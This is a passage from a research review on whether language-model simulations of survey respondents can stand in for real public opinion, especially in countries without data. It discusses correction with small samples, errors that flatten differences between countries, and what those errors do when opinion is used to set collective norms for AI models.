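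Researchers could use existing surveys to compare regressions with language models by withholding a whole region at a time. For example, they could remove every sub-Saharan country from a worldwide survey, then estimate each one's answers from the remaining countries, once with a regression and once with a language model given the same figures. This would show which method is more accurate when a country's neighbours are missing too. Until someone runs this test, a developer has good reason to prefer real answers from nearby countries when they are available, but little evidence for choosing between a simulation and a regression when no nearby country has been surveyed.

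## Whether a small local sample can check and correct a simulation

A developer with no survey from the country or a neighboring one might still be able to pay for a few hundred interviews. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, call for a "middle path" between simulating people and asking them. Under this approach, the developer would simulate the whole country's answers to a question, ask a small random sample of its people the same question, and use their answers to measure and remove the simulation's error. The correction works, but at the simulation accuracy researchers have measured so far, almost all the information in the corrected estimate comes from the interviews.

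### Testing on other countries

Without local interviews, a developer can test the simulation only in countries that already have survey data. The developer hides Kenya's survey results, simulates Kenyans, compares the two, and repeats this for every surveyed country. If the simulation misses by eight points on average, the developer assumes it will miss by about eight in Niger too.

That assumption is doubtful, because countries don't lack surveys by chance. The military rule and unrest that prevented surveys in Niger and Sudan may also change opinion, and they make it harder for people to publish text that would help a model learn about the change. The countries hidden in such a test were all peaceful and open enough for interviewers to work there.

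Models may also have seen the hidden results in training, which would inflate their scores on the test. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this contamination and describes one way to detect it, which is to give a model the first words of a test question and see whether it completes the rest exactly. A researcher could try the same with a published survey table. But a model that fails to complete the table might still have learned the main result from a news article.

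Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a pattern that fits this worry. One simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on which party Americans would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the tests, sells surveys of real people. Questions about parties may also be easy to predict for other reasons. Still, a developer asking about chatbot norms is asking a new question.

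The developer also has to decide which kind of accuracy to test. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Predictive validity means that simulated answers match those of the individual people being simulated. Distributional validity means that the average, spread and shape of the answers are right. Substantive validity means that an analysis of the simulated data, such as a comparison of age groups, gives the same result as real data would. They don't combine the three into one score, because a simulation can do well on one and badly on another, and any weighting would be arbitrary.

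Estimating the share of a country that supports a norm requires distributional validity, while finding out whether the young and old disagree requires substantive validity. This framework is useful for planning a test, but every part of it compares simulated answers with real ones, so in a country with no data, someone has to collect some.

### How the correction works

Rectification means comparing simulated answers with those from a smaller human sample and using the errors to correct the simulated estimate. Survey statisticians have used the same logic for decades with simpler predictions.

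Suppose interviewers ask 200 randomly chosen people whether a chatbot should give medical advice, and 41% say yes. The developer then simulates the same 200 people from details such as age, sex and education, and 60% of the simulated people say yes. In a much larger simulated population, built from the census, 62% say yes. The simulated result for the 200 people was 19 points too high, so the developer subtracts 19 points from 62% to get a corrected estimate of 43%.

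The general formula lets the developer choose how heavily to rely on the simulation:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated population mean − simulated mean for the interviewed people)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 41 + (62 − 60) = 43%. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the simulation and reports 41%.

The overall level of the simulation does not affect the estimate. If every simulated figure were ten points higher, the twins would be at 70% and the population at 72%, and the estimate would still be 43%. The simulation contributes only the two-point difference between its figures for the population and for the people who happened to be interviewed. That difference might arise because the sample included too many older people, and the model predicts that older people are less keen on medical advice from chatbots. The simulation can then help to correct for chance imbalances in the sample.

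If the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the developer simulated, the difference in brackets is zero on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any λ, even if the model is badly biased. The choice of λ affects only the estimate's precision.

### How much the simulation adds

Let y be a person's real answer and s the simulated one. With n interviews and a simulated population so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the variance of the estimate is:

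Var(y − λs) / n = (σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_s + λ²σ_s²) / n

Here σ_y and σ_s are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them across people, which measures individual-level accuracy. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_y/σ_s, where it equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²)/n. An estimate from interviews alone has a variance of σ_y²/n, so with the best λ, n interviews combined with the simulation give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) interviews alone.

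The table applies this to 200 interviews. The last column assumes that simulated answers vary as much as real ones. They usually vary less, which would make the losses in that column smaller.

| Correlation (ρ) | Worth of 200 interviews, best λ | Worth of 200 interviews, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 201 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |

Using λ = 1 with a weak model is worse than ignoring the simulation, because it adds the noise in the simulated answers to the noise in the real ones.

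The first row is roughly the best within-country correlation that Wang found in Europe. The second comes from a much more favourable test. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated Americans who had each spent about 145 minutes answering 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulated twins. Some of the studies had never been published, which reduces the risk that the model had seen the results. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was 0.197.

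In the invented case, the best λ is 0.2 because the correlation is 0.2 and the spreads are equal, so the estimate moves from 41% to 41.4%. The margin of error at 95% confidence shrinks from about 6.8 points to 6.7. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 208 interviews, and real people supply 200 (96%) of those. The level of the estimate also comes from real people.

Even a correlation of 0.2 may be too optimistic for a data-poor country. The developer has to use the same kinds of details to simulate the whole population as to simulate the interviewed people, and no census contains 500 answers about each person's personality and finances. The correlation was lower when Peng and colleagues gave the model only demographic details. The twins were also more accurate for Americans with more education and higher incomes. Chen and colleagues compared models with a simple lookup table at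 predicting individuals' answers, and the models did relatively worse on the World Values Survey than on an American survey.

Rectification can still be worth doing. At tens of dollars per interview, eight extra interviews are worth a few hundred dollars, and simulating a few thousand people costs much less. But a developer who hopes to replace 1,000 interviews with 200 interviews and a model would need a correlation of about 0.89.

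### What rectification achieved in American surveys

Wei and Zhu tested rectification on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. For the wider population, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey, which has people's demographic and economic details but not their answers to these questions. The best language-model predictions improved estimates of averages as much as 2.6% more interviews would have on the health survey and 2.8% more on the opinion survey. By the formula above, these gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.16.

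Statistical models trained on other people's answers did better, with average gains of 6.5% to 12.2%. The gains were much larger for a few questions, including self-rated health (about a third) and legalising marijuana (more than a fifth). They were small for most social and political attitudes because demographic details predicted these poorly.

One advantage of language models is that they can predict answers to a question without training on other people's answers to it. On self-rated health, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a correlation of 0.443 with people's actual answers. A statistical model trained on 100 people reached about 0.33, and it needed roughly 1,000 people to match GPT-5-mini. With a correlation of 0.443, adding the predictions to 200 interviews would give about the same precision as 249 interviews alone. This is the strongest case for adding a language model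 to a small survey on a new subject, but health is unusually easy to predict from age, income and employment, and the respondents were American.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, measured how rectification changes the error. They used three American survey questions: how many calories people ate in a day, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. For each question, they drew 100 real answers and simulated everyone else with four models, including GPT-4o mini.

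The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true average. The last column shows how many extra interviews the simulation was equivalent to, as a range from the worst question to the best.

| How they simulated people | Error, simulation alone | Error, corrected with λ = 1 | Error, corrected with tuned λ | Gain in interviews, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
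| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Profile and a summary of past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |
| Model trained on the survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
| Model trained on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |

Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than a baseline that used no language model. The baseline, which repeated people's calorie intake from another day and answered the two opinion questions at random, missed by 24.1%.

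Most of the drop in error from 56% to 4% came from the 100 interviews, which would have given an unbiased estimate by themselves. The average tuned λ was about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, where the estimate was therefore very close to the plain average of the interviews. Adding the simulation to the 100 interviews made the estimate as precise as one from 101 to 114 interviews alone. The 114 came from models that had a summary of what the same people had eaten on another day. With λ = 1, every method gave a less precise estimate than the interviews alone.

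Correcting a national estimate can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to seven groups in the calorie data, the error fell for six, including Mexican Americans (from 7.8% to 4.8%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). A developer who cares about a minority would need to interview enough of its members to check whether the correction improves the estimate for them.

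### Dividing interviews between training and correction

Researchers can also train the model on real answers, but they then need different answers to correct it. The model will predict the answers it was trained on unusually well, so its error on those answers will understate its error for people whose answers it wasn't trained on.

Krsteski and colleagues tried five ways of dividing 1,000 real answers about calories, using between 10% and 80% for training and the rest for correction. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Training on more of the answers increased the precision that the simulation added, but made the estimates less accurate and less stable. The researchers recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

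It's doubtful whether a developer should use any interviews for training if the aim is a single national figure. Setting aside 200 of 1,000 interviews for training leaves 800 for correcting the estimate. For those 800 to give as precise an estimate as the original 1,000, the trained model's predictions would need a correlation of 0.45 with individual answers. Training makes more sense if the developer wants a model that can answer follow-up questions, because rectification corrects a figure but leaves the simulated answers as biased as before.

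With a small budget, it may be better to give some questions more interviews than others. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), giving more interviews to questions whose simulated answers were harder to correct cut the average squared error by 11.4%, compared with plain averages from equal-sized samples, and by 10.5% on a separate American political survey. Most of the gain came from reallocating the interviews, and the correction formula contributed little.

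Whether a question was hard depended on the kind of error the model made as well as its size. An error that is the same for everybody, such as being 20 points too high, is easy to correct, but a model that is right on average adds almost nothing if it is wrong about individuals in unpredictable ways.

### When the sample isn't random

Everything so far assumes that the people interviewed represent the country. Wei and Zhu warn that rectification doesn't correct for people the survey can't reach or who refuse to take part. If all 200 interviews take place in the capital, the developer will correct the simulation towards opinion in the capital.

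The simulated population also has to represent the same country. If the last census predates a war, the profiles may describe a population that has since moved or fled. The two simulated means would then differ for reasons other than random sampling, and the correction would add a new error.

These problems are worst in the countries that most need the method. If interviewers can't travel, the developer might have to interview people by phone, and very few of the Kenyans approached for Lau and colleagues' phone survey took part. The developer has no local sample to correct the simulation with in places where nobody can conduct interviews at all.

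### Checking many questions at once

A small sample may be more valuable for deciding whether to trust the simulation on questions that interviewers didn't ask. Suppose the 200 people answer 20 questions instead of one. Part of the gap between the simulated and real figures is just sampling error, which the developer can subtract:

typical simulation error² = average squared gap − average sampling variance

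If the gaps are typically 12 points and the sampling error is 3.5, the simulation's typical error is √(144 − 12), or about 11.5 points.

For a new question on which opinion is evenly divided, a simulated figure with a typical error of 11.5 points is about as accurate as 19 interviews. If the check had shown a typical error of five points, the figure would be as accurate as about 100 interviews. A developer could then simulate hundreds of further questions for almost nothing, far less than interviews would cost. This is a better reason to combine simulation with interviews than the small gain in precision on a question people have already answered.

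The errors measured so far are closer to the discouraging case. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was off by 0.352 standard deviations, and more detailed profiles didn't make the averages more accurate. Peng and colleagues compare this error to that from interviewing about ten people, though the exact calculation gives eight. By the same calculation, the Singapore simulation by Lam and colleagues, which was off by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, was about as accurate as interviewing six people per question.

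The check also applies only to questions similar to those it includes. Peng and colleagues' twins did better on social questions than on political ones. A developer interested in norms for AI should therefore include some about AI among the 20 questions, rather than rely on ones about religion or trust that other surveys have asked for decades.

### Borrowing answers from other countries

If no local interviews are possible, a developer can train a model on real answers from elsewhere. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict the distribution of a country's answers to World Values Survey questions. The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. They tested the models on eight African countries, 11 middle-income countries and a set of questions, all of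 which were left out of the training data.

Training substantially raised the scores for the African countries (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence). For one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.650 to 0.881 on questions the model had seen answered for other countries, and from 0.589 to 0.783 on new questions. Scores also improved on a Pew survey that was not used in training.

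However, Cao and colleagues also replaced the country's name with another chosen at random. The trained model still scored 0.826 on the familiar questions and 0.751 on the new ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions and more than four-fifths on new ones didn't depend on having the right country's name. The model had mostly learned how people around the world tend to answer surveys. That is useful, and the trained models generally beat simpler methods such as nearest neighbours, but it gives a developer little information about how Ethiopians differ from everyone else. The predictions also still varied too little between countries.

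This method needs no data from the target country, only national results from many others, preferably on the same question. It is better suited to a country left out of a survey that covered its neighbours than to a question about AI that nobody has asked. The African test also included only the four sub-Saharan countries in the World Values Survey, whose results may have been in the models' original training text.

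In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models on individuals' answers instead of national results. They gave each model 11 details about a person, such as religion, income and occupation, and rewarded it for choosing that person's answer. The training examples covered ten countries and 16 questions. On eight countries outside the training data, including Nigeria and Pakistan, accuracy rose by 16.2% for the smallest of four Qwen models and 5.3% for the largest.

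Before training, Zhu and colleagues removed cases in which people with identical profiles gave different answers. This made the training examples clearer but removed some of the disagreement that a simulated public should show. Even then, their best model chose the right answer only 48.6% of the time for new kinds of people in the ten training countries, about the same as GPT-4o at 48.5%. Accuracy was much lower on questions that divide people more evenly (a correlation of −0.857). So the method can run without any survey answers from Nigeria, but it is least reliable on contested questions, where a developer most needs to know what Nigerians think.

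### Using a country's answers to other questions

The remaining methods need a survey of the country itself, but that survey doesn't have to include the question being simulated. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took real people's answers to questions about basic values, such as religion, authority and self-expression, and rewrote them as short descriptions. A model then answered other questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers.

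Across ten places, these value personas usually predicted national averages better than a country label or a demographic profile. The improvement was largest for countries that appear rarely in training text, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the personas made only a small difference, which suggests the personas already supplied most of what the model would otherwise infer from the country's name.

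Abels and colleagues then widened the spread of answers, which was too narrow, without moving the average. If p is the model's probability for an option with value r, the new probability q is:

q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and β then shifts them up or down the scale until the average returns to its original value. T is set using the real spread of answers on other questions. Both steps therefore need individual survey answers, which for the personas must come from the target country, so the method can extend a survey of Ghana but can't replace one.

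Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models even more information: each person's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey, five demographic details and the overall answer shares. The models then had to predict 14 other answers. The best model got 52.1% right, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest trained on other respondents. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the central dispute in its politics, the language models averaged 23.3% and the random forest 56.1%.

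Someone who already has the overall answer shares doesn't need to simulate the national result. But a person's other answers clearly carry more information than demographics, since a regression using demographics alone reached only 47.0%. That could make rectification more worthwhile in a country with a recent general survey. Suppose the survey had 1,000 respondents and interviewers can call back 200 of them with new questions about AI. The developer could use the other 800 people's earlier answers to simulate their responses to the new questions. If this raised the correlation to 0.4, the 200 new interviews would give about as much precision as 229 interviews without simulation. A regression could use the same earlier answers, so the developer should test both methods on new answers withheld from them and keep the one that predicts those answers better.

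## What simulation errors do to collectively set AI norms

A developer who has no local interviews might still use uncorrected simulated opinion to write norms for an AI model. The developer chooses the questions, simulates each country's answers, weights each country, and sets the level of support a norm needs. They then write the result as a rule in a collective specification or as preference data, and train a model on it.

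Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a similar process with real people in Collective Constitutional AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes that project as part of a wider shift from internal company policies to published specifications that change from version to version. Outsiders can dispute a norm once it is published, but they can't tell from its wording that the opinion data behind it was wrong.

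### Choosing and wording the questions

Errors can enter before anyone simulates an answer, because a public can only support norms that someone asks about. Agarwal and colleagues had to choose which questions to include when they built PLURAL, their training dataset, from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study. They sorted 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 that they judged to be about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. The other 18 were about facts, beliefs or personal habits. The two researchers who sorted them initially agreed on only 79.7% of the groups, so deciding which questions are about values is partly a matter of opinion.

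Simulated respondents add another problem because their answers can depend on how the question is laid out. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on World Values Survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 14.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.6%. On American questions, reversing the order changed about 10% of each model's answers, while running the same prompt again changed only 1% to 3%. A developer can easily catch some of these errors by running every question in both orders and discounting any majority that depends on the order.

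### How an error in one country changes the result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot serving two countries should tell parents when their teenage children ask it about drugs. Country A has a quarter of the two countries' combined population, and 60% of its people support telling parents. Country B has the other three quarters, and 30% of its people support it. The simulation gets A exactly right but estimates support in B at 48%, because it pulls B's answers towards A's. Models tend to drift towards American answers, which could produce an error like this.

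The table shows what happens under three possible rules.

| Rule for adopting the norm | Real support | Simulated support | Correct decision | Decision from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all people | 37.5% | 51% | Reject | Adopt |
| Majority, with equal weight for each country | 45% | 54% | Reject | Adopt |
| At least 40% support in every country | 30% in B | 48% in B | Reject | Adopt |

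With weighted averages, each country's error counts in proportion to its weight:

overall error = Σ (country's weight × country's error)

When every person counts equally, B's error of 18 points becomes an overall error of 13.5 points (0.75 × 18). Real support is 12.5 points short of a majority, so the error is just large enough to reverse the decision. Weighting countries equally reduces the overall error to nine points, but it also gives less weight to B's opposition. Real support is then only five points short, so a smaller error would reverse the decision. Changing the weights therefore doesn't reliably protect against a bad simulation.

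The 40% rule is meant to stop a large or enthusiastic country from imposing a norm on a reluctant one. It lets B veto the norm, but the developer checks only B's simulated support, which is too high to trigger the veto. A rule requiring 50% support everywhere would have led to the right decision, because B's real and simulated figures are both below 50%. The simulation error changes the decision when the threshold falls between the two figures, and a developer without survey data can't tell whether it does.

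An error in the other direction can block a norm that should pass. If the simulation exaggerated the difference between the countries and put support in B at 10%, it would correctly show no overall majority. But a rule requiring 25% support in every country would then reject the norm, even though B's real support of 30% meets the threshold.

The developer can at least calculate how small an error would change the decision. Under the first rule, the simulation would only have to overestimate B by a little more than 1.3 points. Under the other two, it would have to be off by more than eight points. With errors averaging 7.6 points, as Claude's did in the climate study, any of the three decisions could change.

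### Why more simulated respondents don't help

Simulated respondents are so cheap that a developer might try to fix the estimate for B by adding thousands more. But a larger sample only reduces random variation. The typical error also includes the simulation's bias, which stays the same however many respondents (n) there are:

typical error² = bias² + p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the simulated share, 0.48, and the bias is 0.18. Increasing the number of simulated people from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 18.7 points to 18.0. But it shrinks the usual margin of error from about ten points to one, which makes the estimate look ten times as precise.

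Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a true figure of 40% and a simulated one of 60%. They use a wider margin of error than usual, but it excludes the true figure once there are about 18 or more simulated answers.

They propose limiting the number of simulated answers instead. A researcher uses similar questions that real people have answered to find how many simulated answers can go into an estimate before its margin of error misses the real result too often. That number, after an adjustment for the margin's extra width, indicates how many real respondents the model is worth. On 385 American opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points. Like other ways of checking a simulation, this method needs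 real answers to similar questions.

Adding more countries helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a developer gives N countries equal weight, each country's figure has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ across countries:

typical error of the average = σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If the estimates for 50 countries are each typically off by eight points and their errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by about 1.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between countries, the average is off by about 5.7 points, however many more countries are added. Wang's European study suggests that shared errors are a serious risk, since the simulated answers were too high on average in all 30 countries.

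*General Decision Models* (2026) used about 330,000 simulated voters, with thousands in each state, to reproduce the 2024 US presidential election state by state. When the profiles contained only demographic details, the simulation wrongly gave some states to Kamala Harris but none to Donald Trump. Liberal Republicans in the simulation switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump, and adding more voters of the same kind would have repeated this shared error.

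### Flattened countries

In the two-country example, the simulation shrank a 30-point difference to 12 points. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, developed a measure of this kind of error. For each question, they calculate the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all the countries. They then compare the simulated countries with the real ones:

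divergence preserved = divergence among simulated countries / divergence among real countries

A result below 100% is called flattening, and one above 100% is called caricature. The invented simulation would score only about 16%, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between countries.

Chae and colleagues tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and on a personality questionnaire in three of those countries. They described the simulated people in three ways. The last column of the table converts the scores into approximate differences between countries, using the square-root relationship.

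| Description of the simulated people | Divergence preserved | Approximate size of differences, compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times as large |
| Short persona, expanded by a model | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times as large |
| Detailed profile built from a fixed list of traits | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times as large |

The detailed profiles reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight combinations of model and questionnaire. Yet in six of the eight, they also came closest to the real answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each simulated country with its real counterpart. A developer who chose a method by that measure would usually have chosen the one that made countries look most alike.

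This can happen because the errors in each country's simulated answers are much larger than the differences between countries. Chae and colleagues showed this by moving every country in the real World Values Survey data a fifth of the way towards the average. This removed 38% of the divergence in the answers, but the error it introduced was only 0.5% of the error in a typical simulation, far too small for a standard accuracy score to reveal.

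Their measure captures how much countries differ but not in which direction, so a simulation that swapped the figures for A and B would score 100%. The detailed profiles also used the same list of traits for every country, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the flattening. A profile based on a country's own census might do better.

### False consensus within a country

The same thing can happen to minorities within a country. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 tries. When they swapped the percentages, it settled on B. Yet when they asked the model to describe the distribution, it correctly gave a 70/30 split. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, couldn't fix this. They calculate that some tasks would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum allowed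 is 2.

Suppose a country has ten equally large groups, each of which supports a norm by 60% to 40%. If every simulated person gives the most common answer in their group, the simulation shows unanimous support and omits the 40% who disagree. If instead six groups support the norm by 60% to 40% and the other four oppose it by the same margin, real support is 52%. The simulation shows 60%, with six groups unanimously in favor and four unanimously against, so it exaggerates both the size of the majority and the division between groups.

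Some models tend to agree whoever they are simulating. On half of the questions tested in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), models consistently produced claims that agreed with the question, whatever the respondent's demographic profile. This is especially dangerous for a developer who asks simulated respondents whether they agree with draft norms.

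Other simulations overstate disagreement between groups. Chen and colleagues measured the gap in agreement between the most and least supportive groups, such as countries, age bands and education levels. On World Values Survey questions, the median gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers was 2.5 times the real one. In 28% of the comparisons, the model showed a gap of at least 25 points when the real gap was no more than ten. It also misidentified the most supportive group in 72% of the comparisons. A developer who required support from every group could drop a widely acceptable norm because the simulation showed a split that doesn't exist.

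Simulated people's opinions may also fit together more neatly than real people's do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations between World Values Survey answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that simulated answers to related questions were too strongly correlated.

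A simulation can correctly estimate support for each norm in a specification and still mislead the developer about whether most people accept the whole document. If 60% of people support one norm, 60% support another, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% support both. If the simulation has the same people support both norms, the pair appears to have a 60% majority.

Asking a model directly for percentages avoids the collapse into one answer. But it doesn't correct a national bias like the one in country B, and separate percentages for each norm don't show how many people accept the whole set.

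### Turning real answers into training data

A developer can use a language model without having it invent survey answers. In PLURAL, the strongest survey-based alternative, Agarwal and colleagues turned the real answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples. For each person and group of questions, a model wrote everyday situations in which someone might ask an AI for advice, with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that contradicted them. A second prompt expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot response.

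The models generated the situations and the wording, while the survey answers determined which reply was preferred. The models could still make mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. But when the researchers checked 50 examples by hand, 98% followed the person's real answers. A simple classifier also identified a person's country, out of five, with 78.0% accuracy from the generated replies and 89.4% from the original survey answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

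They then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries and tested these versions on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study of middle managers' values in 62 societies. Training reduced the model's average distance from the country's GLOBE profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Two Qwen models trained for Brazil improved by only 6% to 7%. GLOBE provides an independent check because PLURAL wasn't built from it, but middle managers may not share the values of the rest of their country.

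The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Against the untrained model's reply, judges chose the PLURAL version with a probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result could have been chance. The judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so an ordinary user would probably notice a smaller difference. Most of the Indian and Brazilian judges were young men.

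Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find enough judges in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on Prolific. Zimbabwe is the only African country among the 20, so nobody from Africa judged whether the method had captured their country's values.

For India, training data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data based on fictional personas from a collection called PersonaHub. Both versions used the same process and about 5,000 examples, but the PersonaHub version included no survey answers. Real answers therefore made the training data considerably better, even though a language model wrote the text in both cases.

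This evidence comes from only one country and one model, however. The personas were those that contained the word "India", and nobody had selected them to match the Indian population. Carefully simulated answers from a representative set of profiles might close some of the gap. PLURAL also can't supply values for a country that isn't in the survey, such as Niger, and a developer who used simulated answers instead would bring back the errors that real answers avoid.

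Even with real answers, the developer still has to decide which norms to adopt. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, PLURAL includes examples that defend bribery. The developer has to choose weights and a decision rule, and decide which views can't become norms even if a majority holds them.

### What training does to the differences

Training can make a model understate the differences between countries even when the opinion data is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that the GLOBE scores of their five country versions were only about 18% as far apart as those of the real countries, although each version had moved closer to its own country. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies, instead of learning from pairs of replies, preserved up to 30% of the distance, so some of the loss came from the training method and not from the data.

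The same problem may affect minority views within a country. Jang and colleagues followed an open model called OLMo 2 through the stages of training that come after its initial training on text. They asked it to produce answers in set proportions and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match those proportions. That share rose from 24% before these stages to 32%, 41% and then 44% after successive ones. Even if preference data correctly records that 30% of country B supports a norm, the finished model might still follow the majority view every time. A developer who wants the model to reflect the 30% would therefore have to test its answers after training.

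Simulation errors can also reappear in later models. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that people may publish simulated answers as if they came from humans, and that developers may then train new models on them. If researchers also used those answers as their human benchmark, comparing a simulation with the benchmark would no longer expose the error.

### Simulating the procedure instead of the public

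Simulation can also help design the process for setting norms, without predicting what any country thinks. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for nationally developed AI models, using Denmark as its example. Citizens suggest and challenge provisions of an AI constitution, and a committee of citizens and developers decides which to include. The researchers simulated this process to see how many people acting in bad faith it could withstand.

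The 1,000 simulated citizens are simple agents that follow probabilities set by the researchers, not language models answering surveys. For example, an honest citizen's proposal has a 5% chance of being harmful, while a saboteur's has a 90% chance. Half of the committee's 50 seats go to randomly chosen citizens and half to developers, all of whom the researchers assume to be honest.

A run passed if no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. At least 95% of runs passed until saboteurs exceeded 55% of citizens when they proposed harmful provisions, 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65% when they used a mixture of the two tactics.

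These limits sound high, but they depend heavily on honest developers holding committee seats. If 55% of citizens are saboteurs, they hold only about 14 of the 50 seats on average. When developers held a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were saboteurs, almost everything the committee adopted in the typical run was harmful. With developers in three quarters of the seats, almost nothing was. But giving developers that many seats means citizens lose control of the process, and it offers no protection if the developers are the ones acting in bad faith.

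In the simulation, the committee also fell behind when there were no saboteurs. It could handle 20 items per round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round as well as challenges to existing ones. At the end, an average of 465 items were still waiting, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the document. The backlog follows from the rules and the workload, so an organiser can learn from it even if the simulation doesn't reflect Danish opinion.

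*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) has language-model agents with invented personas govern themselves under different electoral systems, constitutions and rules for debate. These agents behave in richer ways than simple agents that follow fixed probabilities, but the results apply to people only if the language-model agents react to institutions as people do. With the simple agents, a reader can at least see and change every assumption.

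Beltoft and colleagues also suggest a way to record disagreement instead of forcing every question to a single answer. They would give each provision one of three labels:

- **Settled:** people have discussed the provision and nobody has a serious objection. Basic human rights protections are settled from the start.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after discussing it. The document contains a main version and one or more minority versions, and says who proposed each and why.
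- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open until someone uses the model in a particular setting, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

Anyone can ask the committee to mark a provision as contested, but they must show that the disagreement has survived an informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group and is about values, not facts. The same people draft the main and minority versions, so that the minority version isn't badly written. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can make a minority version the main one.

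This would limit the damage in the two-country example. The simulated figures of 60% and 48% still show a divided public, so the developer would have reason to treat the norm as contested. The wrong version would become the main one, but the version most people in B prefer would stay in the document, where a later review could promote it. If the simulation had turned every group's narrow majority into unanimity, the developer would probably have marked the norm as settled and left out B's objections.

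Simulated respondents could therefore help a committee find confusing wording or choose which provisions to discuss first, but they can't show that a provision is settled. They also can't show that it is contested in Beltoft and colleagues' sense, because simulated answers don't reveal whether a disagreement would survive a discussion among real people. A committee wastes some time if it discusses a disagreement that exists only in the simulation, but it may never hear from the people who disagree if it relies on a false consensus.

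## Auditing AI models against simulated opinion

An opinion audit measures how far a trained model's own answers to survey questions differ from those of each country's people. The model answers as it would answer any user, rather than playing a Nigerien or a Dane. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), an early audit of this kind, compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

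### GlobalOpinionQA

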